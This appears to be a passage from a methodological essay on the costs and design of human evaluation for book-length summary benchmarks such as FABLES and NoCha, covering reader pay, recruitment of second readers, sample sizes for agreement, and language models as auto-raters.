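Comparing two readers' labels requires two people who have read the same book, and FABLES had a second reader for only two of its 26 books. Kim and colleagues write that having several readers for every book would have been "unfeasible" because of the difficulty and cost of "finding multiple individuals who have read the same book". The published figures suggest that the difficulty was a larger obstacle than the cost.

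### What the labelling costs

Kim and colleagues paid readers $200 per book. A reader took about 11 hours to check a book's five summaries, so the pay was about $18 an hour. Checking the summaries of all 26 books cost $5,200, or $40 per summary and about $1.65 per claim.

The fee was fixed, but the time readers needed varied, with a standard deviation of more than six hours. A reader who needed 17 hours earned less than $12 an hour, while one who finished in five earned $40.

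FABLES readers checked 11 claims an hour on average, or over five minutes per claim, partly because they also wrote reasons and looked for quotations. Most labelling is faster. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people took one to two hours to judge whether "they" referred to one person or several in 100 examples.

For NoCha, Karpinska and colleagues paid the second readers between $1.66 and $2.77 per claim, depending on what each reader asked for. The total was $285 for 152 claims, or about $1.90 each. The paper also gives a count of 128 claims, which would make it $2.23 each. The people who wrote NoCha's claims earned $18 to $30 an hour. If the second readers earned the same, they checked about 11 claims an hour.

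Karpinska and colleagues spent $3,330 on annotation, less than a tenth of it on second readers. About $2,800 went to the people who wrote the 1,001 pairs of claims, at $3 to $5 a pair, and $242 went to those who judged how much of the book was needed to check each pair. Checking someone else's labels is therefore cheap if the checker already knows the book.

### What the reading costs

These two studies paid almost nobody to read. Karpinska and colleagues estimate that an average book takes at least 8 to 10 hours to read. Wu and colleagues, who did pay people to read for OpenAI's 2021 study, report an average of over 12 hours. *Fourth Wing* has about 184,000 words, nearly twice the NoCha average, so it would take 15 to 19 hours by Karpinska and colleagues' estimate.

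The following table is an illustration, not a record of what anyone spent. It applies the FABLES rate of about $18 an hour to 26 books, with 11 hours of labelling per reader and, where needed, 12 hours of reading:

| Readers for each book | Hours of paid work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One, who already knows the book | 286 | $5,200 |
| Two, who both already know it | 572 | $10,400 |
| Two, one of whom is paid to read it | 884 | $16,000 |
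| Two, who are both paid to read it | 1,196 | $22,000 |

If reading took only 8 hours, the last figure would be about $18,000. The table leaves out the price of the books, the cost of finding readers and the researchers' time.

Paying someone to read a book costs the same however many claims they then check, so the cost per claim is higher when they check fewer. FABLES has 121 claims per book, and paying for twelve hours of reading at $18 an hour would roughly double its cost per claim, from $1.65 to $3.44. NoCha's second readers checked only about 25 claims per book, so the same payment would have raised the cost per claim from $1.90 to about $10.50.

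### How much pay varies

The table also depends on the hourly rate, and recent studies differ widely:

- The three graduate students who checked results for HAMLET, the system in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, earned $30 an hour plus bonuses for good work.
- Schmidtová and colleagues paid £8 an hour, and another £4.60 to workers who passed an attention check, which brought them up to the UK living wage.
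- *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal advice from language models in China, paid undergraduates $7 an hour and experts with master's degrees in law $15.
- *LiveLongBench* (2025), which tests models on transcripts of live streams, had five students work for two days for about 400 yuan in total, or less than $60.

Two paid readers for each of the 26 books would cost about $36,000 at $30 an hour, or about $8,400 at $7 an hour. The lower total is less than two readers who already knew the books would have cost at the FABLES rate, but the lower rate only helps if the people who accept it can read a long English novel closely.

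### The researchers' own time

The cost of a study includes researchers' time as well as readers' fees. Two of NoCha's researchers each spent around 160 hours on the dataset, writing to the readers, asking about unclear claims and reviewing every pair of claims. Together they spent an average of 19 minutes per pair. At $18 an hour, their 320 hours would have cost nearly $5,800, more than all the readers together received.

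A second reader would not add that many hours, because most of them went into writing and correcting the claims. But someone still has to recruit the second reader, explain the labels, answer questions and look into the disagreements. Kim and colleagues do not report how long this took, and few studies do. A budget that lists only payments to readers will therefore make any human evaluation look cheaper than it was.

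### Could FABLES have afforded a second reader?

At the rate they were already paying, Kim and colleagues could have had every claim in FABLES labelled twice for another $5,200. That would have doubled their spending on readers, but it is less than similar projects spend on computing. Karpinska and colleagues spent about $8,000 on running commercial models for NoCha, over twice what they paid for annotation. Four of NoCha's five researchers had also worked on FABLES, and the two papers acknowledge the same grants.

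*Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts* (2026) is another case like NoCha. Its dataset, about the values that people in news stories act on, cost about $3,200 in model calls and $2,500 in payments for human checking. Over two and a half months, 32 students spent 455 hours on the checking, and some of those hours were unpaid.

The fee alone does not make a second reader unfeasible, since a group that can find $8,000 for model calls can probably find $5,200 for readers if it considers them important enough. Kim and colleagues may still not have had $5,200 to spare in early 2024. They ran their own most expensive model test on only seven of the 26 books, citing their budget.

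Their statement is also about the whole dataset, so it does not explain why they used second readers for only two books. Second readers for five more books would have cost about $1,000 in fees.

Later researchers have nevertheless treated cost as the deciding factor. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) compares ways of summarizing long texts, but it had people check individual claims for only one novel, *Things We Hide from the Light*. The paper calls hiring several people to read books "prohibitively expensive and time-consuming", and cites the $200 to $250 per book that FABLES reported, noting that this excludes reading time. *LongNovel* also lists the cost of human annotation as an obstacle to building such datasets.

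### Finding two people who know the same book

Kim and colleagues could accept almost any keen reader as a first reader because they chose books from the readers' own lists. A second reader is harder to find because the book has already been chosen.

Suppose that a share *p* of the people who answer an advertisement have read a particular novel. The researcher then has to ask 1/*p* people on average to find one reader. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the researcher has to ask *n* people, where *n* is large enough that

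1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≥ 0.95.

The next table shows how fast these numbers grow. The costs are based on paying each person $1.50 for a five-minute questionnaire.

| Share who know the book | People to ask, on average | People to ask for a 95% chance | Average cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 | $3 |
| 10% | 10 | 29 | $15 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 | $150 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | $1,500 |

Finding a second reader costs almost as much as the $200 fee if one person in a hundred has read the book, and more than seven times the fee if one in a thousand has.

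Asking about many books in one questionnaire is much more efficient than searching for readers of each book separately. If each of the 26 FABLES books had been read by 1% of people, and having read one didn't change the odds of having read another, a researcher would need to survey about 385 people on average to find a second reader for every book, at a cost of under $600. If only 0.1% had read each book, it would take about 3,850 people and $5,800.

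Besides knowing the book, a second reader has to be free, careful, and willing to spend 11 hours on the task for $200. If one in four people who know the book meets these conditions, the search needs about 1,540 people instead of 385. It may be hard to find that many applicants on a freelance site at any price, and most of the search would be for readers of the least-read books on the list. A second reader is probably easy to find for *Yellowface* but may not be for *This Impossible Brightness*.

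Even the first reader may not stay available. Karpinska and colleagues collected fewer than ten pairs for some books because the reader had no time to write more.

Some applicants will also turn out to be unsuitable after they have been paid. The crowd workers in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to discard so much of the work that 100 usable examples cost $93.33. Carefully recruited local students, at $68.75 per 100, were cheaper in the end. If a book study had to discard the same share of its readers, each usable set of labels would cost about $455 instead of $200. FABLES took people's word that they had read a book, and someone who skimmed it a year ago could sincerely say they had read it.

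Second readers are easiest to find among people already hired, where Karpinska and colleagues found five of their six. Larger groups contain many more possible pairs of readers. The 14 FABLES readers form 91 pairs, while NoCha's 23 form 253. People who like the same genre are also more likely to have read the same novels. Twenty of the 26 FABLES books appear again in NoCha, perhaps because some of the same people worked on both. A research group that keeps in touch with its readers can therefore avoid much of the search.

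### New books have few readers

Finding several readers for the same book would be easier with famous novels, since half the applicants may well have read *The Great Gatsby*. But models have also seen these novels in training (contamination), so the novels are a poor test of how well a model handles an unfamiliar text.

The newest books are the best for these studies because models are least likely to have been trained on them, but they are also the books that the fewest people have read. Some NoCha readers had advance copies from publishers and wrote claims about novels that were not yet on sale. No model could have been trained on those novels, but hardly anyone else had read them. A second reader becomes easier to find in the months after a novel comes out, but developers are also training new models that may have learned about it, so the researcher has to find both readers before those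 models are in use.

That period can be short. Thirteen of the 16 novels in HAMLET came out in January 2025, and the other three in 2024. One of those three, *Bitter Passage*, came out in June, before the July training cutoff of one of the models tested on it.

The expense therefore recurs with each generation of models. Karpinska and colleagues acknowledge that a test based on new novels needs constant updates, and describe their method as "possibly prohibitively expensive". They had added about ten more books by the time they revised the paper. Anyone repeating FABLES for the models of 2026 would need new books, new readers and another $5,200, or $10,400 for two readers per book. The agreement that Kim and colleagues measured in 2024 would not apply to the new study, because they measured it with different readers, books and summaries.

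Some researchers avoid the problem by having annotators read passages instead of whole books. For its Chinese novels, LongNovel gave 16 annotators passages of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens. Three people worked on each passage, with one writing a summary and the other two revising it. HAMLET's graduate students and crowd workers also judged summaries against single passages. This makes additional annotators easy to find, but it only works when one passage is enough to check a claim, which was not the case for nearly half of NoCha's pairs.

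Shorter texts also make evaluation by a model cheaper. When HAMLET's automatic judge used a passage instead of the full book, the cost of one evaluation fell from $10.50 to $0.53. The paper calls this a 25-fold saving, but it is about 20-fold by these figures.

*SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) replaces human readers with a program that writes questions and answers about novels. The program uses outside sources, such as Wikipedia pages, that the tested models are not shown. The English novels average more than 250,000 tokens, twice the length of those in FABLES, and by Karpinska and colleagues' estimate a person would need 16 to 20 hours to read one. But novels with detailed Wikipedia pages have usually been written about by many people, and a model may have learned the plot from the same page. The method therefore saves the cost of readers but increases the risk of contamination.

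### OpenAI paid two people to read each book

Wu and colleagues had two people read each of their 40 books and refunded the price of the books, which shows that two readers per book are possible. They already employed trained annotators at an hourly wage, so they could assign the reading as work instead of searching for people who knew the books.

This solution is expensive. Eighty readings at 12 hours each come to 960 hours, and writing a summary after each reading took at least 80 more. The readers then rated at least 18 model summaries per book. Wu and colleagues do not report the wage, but at the FABLES rate the reading and writing alone would have cost about $19,000.

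Kim and colleagues could have done the same for FABLES. Paying one more person to read and label each of the 26 books would have cost nearly $11,000, tripling their spending on readers. "Unfeasible" is therefore too strong if people can be paid to read the books. It is a fairer description of their approach of hiring only people who had read each book for pleasure, since the list included some little-known novels.

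Even OpenAI used this method sparingly. Reading and summarizing a book took a person more than 50 times as long as one of the short tasks Wu and colleagues used to train their models. They calculated that the time needed for 100,000 short tasks would have produced at most 2,000 book summaries. They paid people to read whole books only for the final test, and chose their models' settings using ratings of short passages because comparing whole-book summaries would have cost too much.

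## How should a fixed budget be divided among books, claims and readers?

At the FABLES rate, $5,200 pays for about 3,150 labels. That is enough for 26 books with one reader each, 13 books with two, or a mixture. The best division depends on whether the study's goal is to rank models, estimate how often they make mistakes, or measure how much readers agree.

### One reader for all the summaries of a book

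In FABLES, the same reader judged all five summaries of a book, in random order. A strict reader therefore lowers every model's score on that book, which changes the scores more than the ranking. For example, the strict and lenient readers in the two-way FABLES table could have ranked the models the same way despite reporting different error rates.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, measured this advantage for machine translation. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English-German and 13 English-Chinese systems, with three raters for each document. The researchers simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of the ratings, and checked how often a repeated study preserved the direction of every significant difference between systems. For English-German, this happened about twice as often when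 one rater judged all the translations of a document as when raters received translations at random. Giving each rater the same number of translations from every system, but of different documents, generally helped less.

The raters agreed closely on the overall ranking of the systems even though they agreed only weakly on single documents. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.29 between pairs of English-Chinese raters when they ranked the systems on one document. Over all the documents that both had rated, it was 0.85.

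Suppose a reader of book summaries catches a share *s* of false claims and wrongly rejects a share *w* of true ones. If a share *p* of a model's claims is false, the reader will report a share *sp* + *w*(1 − *p*) as false. The reported gap between two models is then (*s* − *w*) times the true gap. A reader who catches 80% of false claims and rejects 3% of true ones will report a 10-point gap as 7.7 points, but will still rank the models in the right order.

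Using one reader to compare two models is fair only if the reader is equally good at catching both models' errors. Suppose one model gets 10% of its claims wrong in obvious ways, and the reader catches 90% of these errors. Another gets 12% wrong in subtle ways, and the reader catches 60%. The reader finds errors in 9% of the first model's claims and 7.2% of the second's, so the worse model looks better. Randomizing the order does not fix this, and neither would adding a second reader who misses the same subtle errors.

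The protection is also incomplete if a model has no summary for some books. Claude 3 Opus did not merge its partial summaries of *Same Time Next Year* and *The Guest*, so Kim and colleagues scored it on 24 books and the other models on 26. If the readers of those two books had rejected 20 percentage points more claims than average, including the books would have raised the other models' error rates by about 1.5 points, which is too little to explain Claude's lead of nearly 13 points over GPT-4.

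Adding a newer model to an old study creates a larger problem, because the new readers may be stricter or more lenient than the original ones, and that will look like a difference between models. Having the new readers relabel one of the old summaries of each book would help to separate differences between readers from differences between models.

### How many claims to label twice

The approximate standard error of kappa also gives the size of the overlap subset needed for a chosen precision. For a 95% interval of kappa ± *h*, the number of claims is

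N = (1.96 / h)² × pₒ(1 − pₒ) / (1 − pₑ)².

With the raw agreement of 0.913 and chance agreement of 0.771 from the two-way FABLES table, an interval of ±0.1 requires about 580 claims:

| Interval around kappa | Claims labelled twice | Cost of the second labels |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.20 | 145 | $240 |
| ±0.15 | 258 | $430 |
| ±0.10 | 580 | $960 |
| ±0.05 | 2,321 | $3,800 |

The 580 claims amount to roughly five FABLES books, which would cost $1,000 if each second reader receives the full $200. Halving the interval again would take almost three quarters of the dataset. An overlap of 580 claims would also narrow the interval for agreement on "false" from 46% to 82% down to about 57% to 75%.

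Better summaries require a larger overlap because readers reject fewer claims. For the imaginary readers who each catch 80% of false claims and accept 97% of true ones, the formula gives an overlap of about 3,000 claims if only 2% of claims are false. This is an overestimate because the formula treats chance agreement as known, although it is estimated from the same labels. A fuller calculation gives about 1,600 claims and lowers the figure for labels like those in FABLES from 580 to about 510. The better summaries still need about three times the overlap.

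### Few claims from many books

All these numbers assume that the claims are independent. If disagreements about the same book have a correlation of just ρ = 0.02, and each book has *m* = 121 claims, the correction for clustering, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, multiplies the required number of claims by 3.4. The overlap then grows from 580 claims to about 1,970, or from five books to more than 16.

Taking fewer claims from each book is much more efficient. The next table divides about 580 second labels in different ways:

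| Books | Claims per book | Interval if ρ = 0.02 | Interval if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 116 | ±0.18 | ±0.35 |
| 10 | 58 | ±0.15 | ±0.26 |
| 26 | 22 | ±0.12 | ±0.18 |
| 58 | 10 | ±0.11 | ±0.14 |

Rechecking 22 claims from every FABLES book would therefore have been more informative than rechecking all the claims from five books. A second reader would need about two hours per book instead of eleven. The claims should come from all five summaries of each book, so that the comparison covers every model.

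The organizers of a 2024 evaluation at TREC, a series of tests of search systems, similarly had human judges check only the first passage cited for each sentence of a system's answer, so that they could cover more topics. Each sentence could cite up to 20 passages, more than the judges had time to read (*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, 2025).

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, show that ignoring such groupings can be misleading. They used social media comments in batches of 20, with the same people rating every comment in a batch for toxicity. When their simulation ignored the batches, 500 labels were enough to distinguish a model from a slightly less accurate one. When it kept each batch together, they needed 2,500. The true increase may be smaller or larger than fivefold, because they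 tried only a few budgets and none between 1,000 and 2,500. A book with 121 claims, all checked by the same second reader, is a much larger batch than those in the study.

Spreading the claims has a price, however, because every additional book needs someone who knows it. If adding a book costs *C* and each label costs *c*, a standard result from survey sampling gives the most economical number of claims per book:

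m = √((C / c) × (1 − ρ) / ρ).

At $1.65 per label, this gives:

| Cost of adding a book | Claims per book if ρ = 0.02 | Claims per book if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| $15, if one applicant in ten knows it | 21 | 9 |
| $150, if one in a hundred knows it | 67 | 29 |
| $216, for 12 hours of paid reading | 80 | 34 |

Someone who was paid to read a novel should therefore label more claims about it than someone who already knew it. But even the figures in the last row don't justify having the second reader label all 121 claims.

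### Giving the second reader more of the rejected claims

The claims that the first reader rejected matter most for studying errors, but a random sample contains few of them. A researcher can include more, provided that the calculation corrects for the oversampling.

Suppose a first reader accepts 900 of 1,000 claims and rejects 100. The second reader labels all 100 rejected claims and a random 100 of the accepted ones. Each accepted claim in the sample then stands for nine, so it gets a weight of 9:

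| First reader | Second reader | Claims in sample | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 98 | 9 | 882 |
| True | False | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| False | True | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| False | False | 60 | 1 | 60 |

Applying the weights raises raw agreement from 79% to 94% and kappa from 0.58 to 0.64. The unweighted figures describe a set of claims in which the first reader rejected half, which is not the share rejected in the models' full output.

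The correction can raise or lower agreement. Agreement on "false" falls from 74% to 67% because the two errors the second reader found among the accepted claims represent about 18 in the full set.

Before allowing for clustering, the weighted kappa has an interval of about ±0.13. A random sample of 200 claims would give about ±0.19, so the selective sample is as precise as a random sample about twice its size. The result still depends heavily on a few claims. If the second reader had rejected three of the accepted claims instead of two, kappa would have been 0.60.

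The second reader should check some accepted claims as well as rejected ones. A second reader who saw only rejected claims could confirm or overturn those rejections but could not find errors that the first reader had missed, and nobody could calculate kappa for the full set. The second reader should see the claims in random order, without the first reader's labels, because someone who knows that half the claims are suspect may start to look for reasons to reject them.

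A study can also decide whether to collect more labels as it goes, for example by asking for a third only when the first two differ. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) think this could make multiple labels more worthwhile, but note that such schemes are harder to carry out and analyze. For a novel, the third label also requires a third person who knows the book.

### More claims or more labels per claim?

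A fixed budget can pay for one label for each of many items, or for several labels for each of fewer items, combined by majority vote. Dorner and Hardt's main result is a proof that one label per item is best for a common task, finding the more accurate of two classifiers. A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as a model that labels claims "true" or "false".

A simplified version of the argument shows why labelling more items once is better than labelling fewer items three times. If each label is correct with probability *q*, the better classifier's expected lead in the test is 2*q* − 1 times its true lead. A majority vote of three people makes the labels more accurate and multiplies the expected lead by 1 + 2*q*(1 − *q*). This factor is never more than 1.5, and it is only 1.18 if people are right 90% of the time. Spending the same money on three times as many items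 divides the random error by √3, or about 1.73.

The full proof covers sufficiently large budgets. For smaller ones, the researchers checked nearly five billion combinations of settings and found none in which several labels per item did better than one. The proof assumes that labelling errors do not favour the worse classifier.

Riley and colleagues reached the same conclusion for ranking translation systems, a task closer to ranking summarizers. Studies with one rating per translation were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings and half as many documents. But they tested only rankings, and their raters were experienced professionals.

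#### Facts and opinions

Other studies support using many raters. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated labels based on five datasets, mostly about toxic comments, unsafe chatbot answers and tweets about jobs. One simulated model gave labels with the same probabilities as people did, and the other's probabilities were slightly distorted. They looked for the cheapest combination of items and raters needed to tell the two models apart.

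The best number of raters per item depended on the measure. For accuracy against the majority label, one or two raters per item were best in both datasets with two labels. For total variation, which compares the spread of people's answers with the model's, the best number ranged from 40 to 240 across the five datasets. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, therefore recommend more items when the goal is to match the majority label, and often more than ten raters per item when the goal is to capture the range of opinion.

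The best number of raters also rose with the number of labels. In simulations with 1,000 ratings in total and one label more common than the rest, accuracy was highest with one rater for two labels, four for four labels and 80 for twelve. A study that keeps all four FABLES labels therefore has a somewhat stronger case for extra readers than one that uses only "true" and "false".

An earlier simulation, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), also found that the best division depends on the measure. Adding ratings per item helped most when the measure was average numerical error, and adding items helped most when it was how often one model beat the other.

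In the 2026 experiments, the advice about accuracy did not hold for every dataset. One rater per item was still best for the toxic comments, but the cheapest successful design used 40 raters per item for a set of chatbot conversations and 100 for a set of possibly offensive texts. Raters in the last two datasets judged safety or offensiveness, on which people's views differ widely.

The result for accuracy applies to a claim such as "Patricia confronts June", because the text of the novel determines whether the claim is true, and readers' labels can be wrong. A claim that a novel "grapples with the scars of colonialism" may be closer to a matter of opinion. Ten readers per book would cost $2,000 at the FABLES rate, so short stories are a more practical way to study how much readers' judgments of such claims vary.

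#### A second reader or another book?

For book studies, "more items" should mean more books, since further claims about the same book repeat much of the same information. Suppose a model's score has variance *B* between books and variance *R* between readers of the same book. With one reader for each of 26 books, the variance of the average score is (*B* + *R*) / 26. Spending $5,200 on a second reader for every book reduces it to *B* / 26 + *R* / 52. Spending the same amount on 26 new books with one reader each reduces it to (*B* + *R*) / 52, which is lower whenever *B* is above zero.

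Adding books also avoids the hardest part of recruitment, because each new reader can bring their own book. But a study with one reader per book can't measure *R*, because it can't separate the effect of a strict reader from the effect of a badly summarized book.

Dorner and Hardt make an exception for studies that need an exact error rate rather than a ranking. The imaginary reader who accepts 97% of true claims would report that 4.5% of claims are false when the real figure is 2%. Labelling more claims would reduce the uncertainty around the 4.5% but would not bring it closer to 2%. Dorner and Hardt also advise collecting several labels for a small sample while designing a test, to find out where people disagree.

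A reasonable compromise for $5,200 is to pay first readers for 22 books instead of 26, and use the remaining $800 for about 480 second labels, 22 per book. With ρ = 0.02, kappa would have an interval of about ±0.13, compared with ±0.33 for the overlap in FABLES. Four fewer books would widen the intervals for the models' scores by about 9%. Sampling more of the rejected claims would improve the estimate of kappa further. Finding the second readers would cost extra.

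### Smaller units and partial labelling

Researchers can also save money by changing what each reader labels. For LongEval, Krishna and colleagues collected judgments of 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles, with three annotators for each judgment. Clause-based scores varied less between annotators than whole-summary ratings did, for the articles as well as the stories (typical spread on a 100-point scale):

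| Summaries | Whole-summary ratings | Clause-based scores |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with copying of long phrases blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Both methods ranked the summarizers in the same order, but the clause-based scores were more precise. The gain was smallest for the biomedical summaries that could not copy long phrases, which are more like summaries of novels in that respect.

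Since labelling every clause is expensive, Krishna and colleagues also tested the effect of labelling only some of them. They drew a different random subset of the existing judgments for each annotator. Scores based on half the clauses ranked the summaries much as the full scores did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89, but the spread between annotators rose by 30–40%. An increase of about that size is expected, because halving a random sample increases its error by 41%.

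Labelling individual clauses lost its advantage over rating whole summaries when annotators labelled too few of them. For biomedical articles, annotators who labelled 30% or less of the clauses differed more from each other than those who rated whole summaries.

Krishna and colleagues warn that partial labelling may work badly for summaries with few errors, which is a concern for book summaries. In FABLES, Claude 3 Opus averaged about 23 claims per summary, and readers called 2.1% of them unfaithful, or about one claim in every two summaries. Someone who labelled half of each summary would find about one unfaithful claim in every four summaries, which is too few to judge a single summary.

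Partial labelling is more useful for comparing models across many books. For the same fee, a reader who already knows two novels could label 60 claims about each instead of 121 about one. If errors in the same book have a correlation of 0.02, the two half-labelled books provide about 55% more information about a model's average score. This gain is much smaller if the researcher also has to pay the reader to read the books.

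Highlighting relevant passages was less successful. Krishna and colleagues planted errors in 50 clauses, mixed them with 50 unaltered ones, and had annotators check them with or without highlighted sentences from the story. Annotators were right 93% of the time without highlights and 92% with automatic ones, and took 48 seconds per clause with the highlights instead of 41. The highlights saved time only on the first few clauses, before annotators knew the story. Most of the annotators who were questioned said they needed to read the whole text anyway.

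### Designs that avoid the second reader

Planting errors in that test also let the researchers measure accuracy directly instead of inferring it from agreement, because they knew which clauses were false. Several larger datasets use the same idea in different ways.

NoCha's pairs of true and false claims make labeling mistakes easier to spot. But the claims are clear-cut, so they are little help in estimating how often a summarizer produces a claim that is only partly right. Shorter texts, such as those in StorySumm, make it cheap to hire several readers and recheck their answers, but they don't test whether a reader remembers what happened 300 pages earlier or whether a model can follow a plot over that many pages.

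*CLIPPER* (2025) uses almost no human labelling. A model first condenses a book into chapter outlines and a summary, then uses these to write true and false claims, with reasoning that shows why each is true or false. The researchers added the intermediate step because claims written directly from the full text contained many flaws. The method produced 19,000 claims, which would have cost over $31,000 for humans to label at $1.65 each.

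The researchers used the claims to train three models, and the best one's accuracy on CLIPPER's own test set rose from 28% to 76%. It also set a new record on NoCha for models with fewer than ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). People wrote most of the claims in NoCha, so this is good evidence that training on synthetic claims helps models check claims in general.

Some synthetic labels may still be wrong. If an outline names the wrong character as the murderer, a claim that repeats the mistake will be labelled true, and no one who has read the novel checks the label. The claims can also cover only what the outlines and summary mention, so they will miss any detail that the model left out at the first step.

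*LongNovel* also has an artificial mix of errors, spread fairly evenly over eight types. In FABLES, by contrast, 70% of the unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues analyzed were about events or the state of a character or relationship.

Planted errors can still improve an ordinary study with one reader per book. A researcher could take claims that a book's reader has accepted, change a name or a motive in 20 of them, and mix these into the next summary. This would cost about $33 more per book. A reader who missed five of the 20 would probably miss at least a quarter of the models' own errors, if those are no easier to notice than the planted ones.

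## Can a language model serve as the second reader?

A model that can process a whole novel could label claims, which would remove the need to find a second person who knows the book. Kim and colleagues tested such models, called auto-raters, in 2024. The best one matched the human readers' labels about as often as two human readers had matched each other, but it was less reliable on false claims.

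### The first tests, in 2024

Kim and colleagues gave each model one claim at a time, with varying amounts of evidence. The test covered seven books, with 654 faithful and 69 unfaithful claims. Claude 3 Opus did best when it had the whole book, with an F1 of 0.955 on faithful claims and 0.582 on unfaithful ones. The F1 for each label is the same as the agreement between the model and the readers on that label.

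If both scores cover all 723 claims, only one table fits them:

| | Model: faithful | Model: unfaithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader: faithful | 623 | 31 | 654 |
| Reader: unfaithful | 28 | 41 | 69 |
| Total | 651 | 72 | 723 |

The model accepted 28 of the 69 claims that readers had rejected, and readers had accepted 31 of the 72 claims it rejected. The model and the readers agreed on 91.8% of claims (kappa 0.54), compared with 91.3% (kappa 0.62) for the two human readers. Agreement on "false" was 58%, compared with 67% in the two-way table for the human readers. The comparison favours the model, because Kim and colleagues had removed the partially supported and unverifiable claims from its test.

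NoCha was harder. GPT-4o, the best model Karpinska and colleagues tested in 2024, got 55.8% of the pairs right, compared with at least 95% for the human second readers. Random guessing gets 25%, because both labels in a pair have to be correct. The commercial models averaged 59.8% on pairs that one or two sentences could settle, but 41.6% on pairs that required information from across the book.

### Later results

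Karpinska and colleagues rank newer models on NoCha's public results page. *CLIPPER* reports that OpenAI's o1-preview led in February 2025 with 67.4%. The strongest models of late 2026 are several generations newer, so that score doesn't show what they can do.

Testing a new model on the FABLES claims would not reliably show whether it can serve as the second reader. Kim and colleagues published the labels and the readers' reasons, and a newer model may have been trained on them. Karpinska and colleagues keep most of NoCha private to prevent this.

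The checking procedure can matter a great deal. For *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) generated new summaries of 22 books, based on FABLES, and extracted 734 claims. Each summary came from merging summaries of smaller sections, and their method traces claims back through those layers. A model picks out the sentences one level down that bear on a claim, gives a verdict, and repeats this with the texts behind those sentences until it reaches the book or gives a set number of negative verdicts in a row.

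With GPT-4o and a limit of three negative verdicts, the method reached an F1 of 0.73 on claims that the book did not fully support. The same model reached 0.51 when it had only 15 passages found by an automatic search. GPT-4.1 Mini, which had the whole book, caught just 17.7% of the unsupported claims. The method needs all the intermediate summaries, which FABLES had not preserved.

The labels in this test also depend partly on FABLES. Metropolitansky and Larson found that a FABLES reader had already accepted the information in 48% of the claims, so they labelled those claims faithful without checking again. Any mistake by a FABLES reader therefore carried over into these labels.

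In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (HAMLET), GPT-4o agreed with experts on whether a sentence was faithful in 91.6% of cases, but it checked each sentence against only a 4,000-token passage, which is much easier than checking against a whole book. An older evaluation method that gave GPT-4o the full text matched the experts in only 52.9% of cases. Some of this gap may come from the labels. If the experts looked only at the passage, they would have rejected a sentence that another chapter supports, and a model with the full text would be marked wrong for accepting it.

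The newest results come from *LongNovel*, published in August 2026, which asks models whether a whole summary contains errors. It reports balanced accuracy, which averages the share of flawed summaries a model detects and the share of error-free ones it passes, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Texts of about 16,000 tokens | Texts of about 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.79 | 0.83 |
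| GPT-5.2-chat | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on LongNovel | 0.77 | 0.76 |

The longest texts have only 100 summaries, so the 95% interval for DeepSeek's score of 0.83 runs from 0.75 to 0.90. Telling Claude to reason step by step raised its score on these texts to 0.75. The small Qwen model improved most, but it had been trained on errors produced the same way as those in the test.

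These scores are weak evidence of how well a model checks individual claims. A model that calls a summary flawed for the wrong reason still gets credit, and one that finds four of five errors scores the same as one that finds all five. A test comparable to FABLES would need a current model, books too recent to be in its training data, and readers who had finished those books.

### When the human label is wrong

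A test of an auto-rater normally treats the human label as correct. To see what this does to the score, take 1,000 claims, 100 of them false, and the imaginary reader who catches 80% of false claims and accepts 97% of true ones. Suppose the auto-rater never makes a mistake:

| | Auto-rater: true | Auto-rater: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader: true | 873 | 20 | 893 |
| Reader: false | 27 | 80 | 107 |
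| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The auto-rater's F1 on "false" is 2 × 80 / (107 + 100) = 0.77. The researcher would conclude that the auto-rater had missed 27 false claims and wrongly rejected 20 true ones, although the reader had made all 47 mistakes. An auto-rater that copied the reader's mistakes would have an F1 of 1.

The problem gets worse as summaries improve. If only 2% of the claims were false, a perfect auto-rater would score 0.49, less than Claude 3 Opus scored in 2024. A low score on a good summarizer's claims may therefore reflect the human reader's errors more than the auto-rater's.

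A human recheck of the 47 disputed claims would reveal this. The checker would know the book but would not be told which label came from the reader. They would side with the auto-rater every time, and its corrected score would be 1. At the FABLES pace of 11 claims an hour, the recheck would take a little over four hours, compared with about 90 for relabelling everything. Rechecking the 59 disputes between Claude 3 Opus and the FABLES readers would have cost about $100 in labelling fees.

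As with two human readers, the recheck should include some claims on which the model and the reader agree, because both may be wrong. If the study compares several auto-raters, the recheck should include the labels that each of them disputed. Correcting only the labels that one auto-rater disputed would raise its score, while the others would still lose points for disagreeing with the reader's remaining mistakes.

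Zhang and colleagues raise a related objection to ranking auto-raters by their agreement with people. If annotators overlook a small error in a mostly accurate summary, an auto-rater that does the same will rank above one that applies the strict rule.

### Testing whether a model can replace a person

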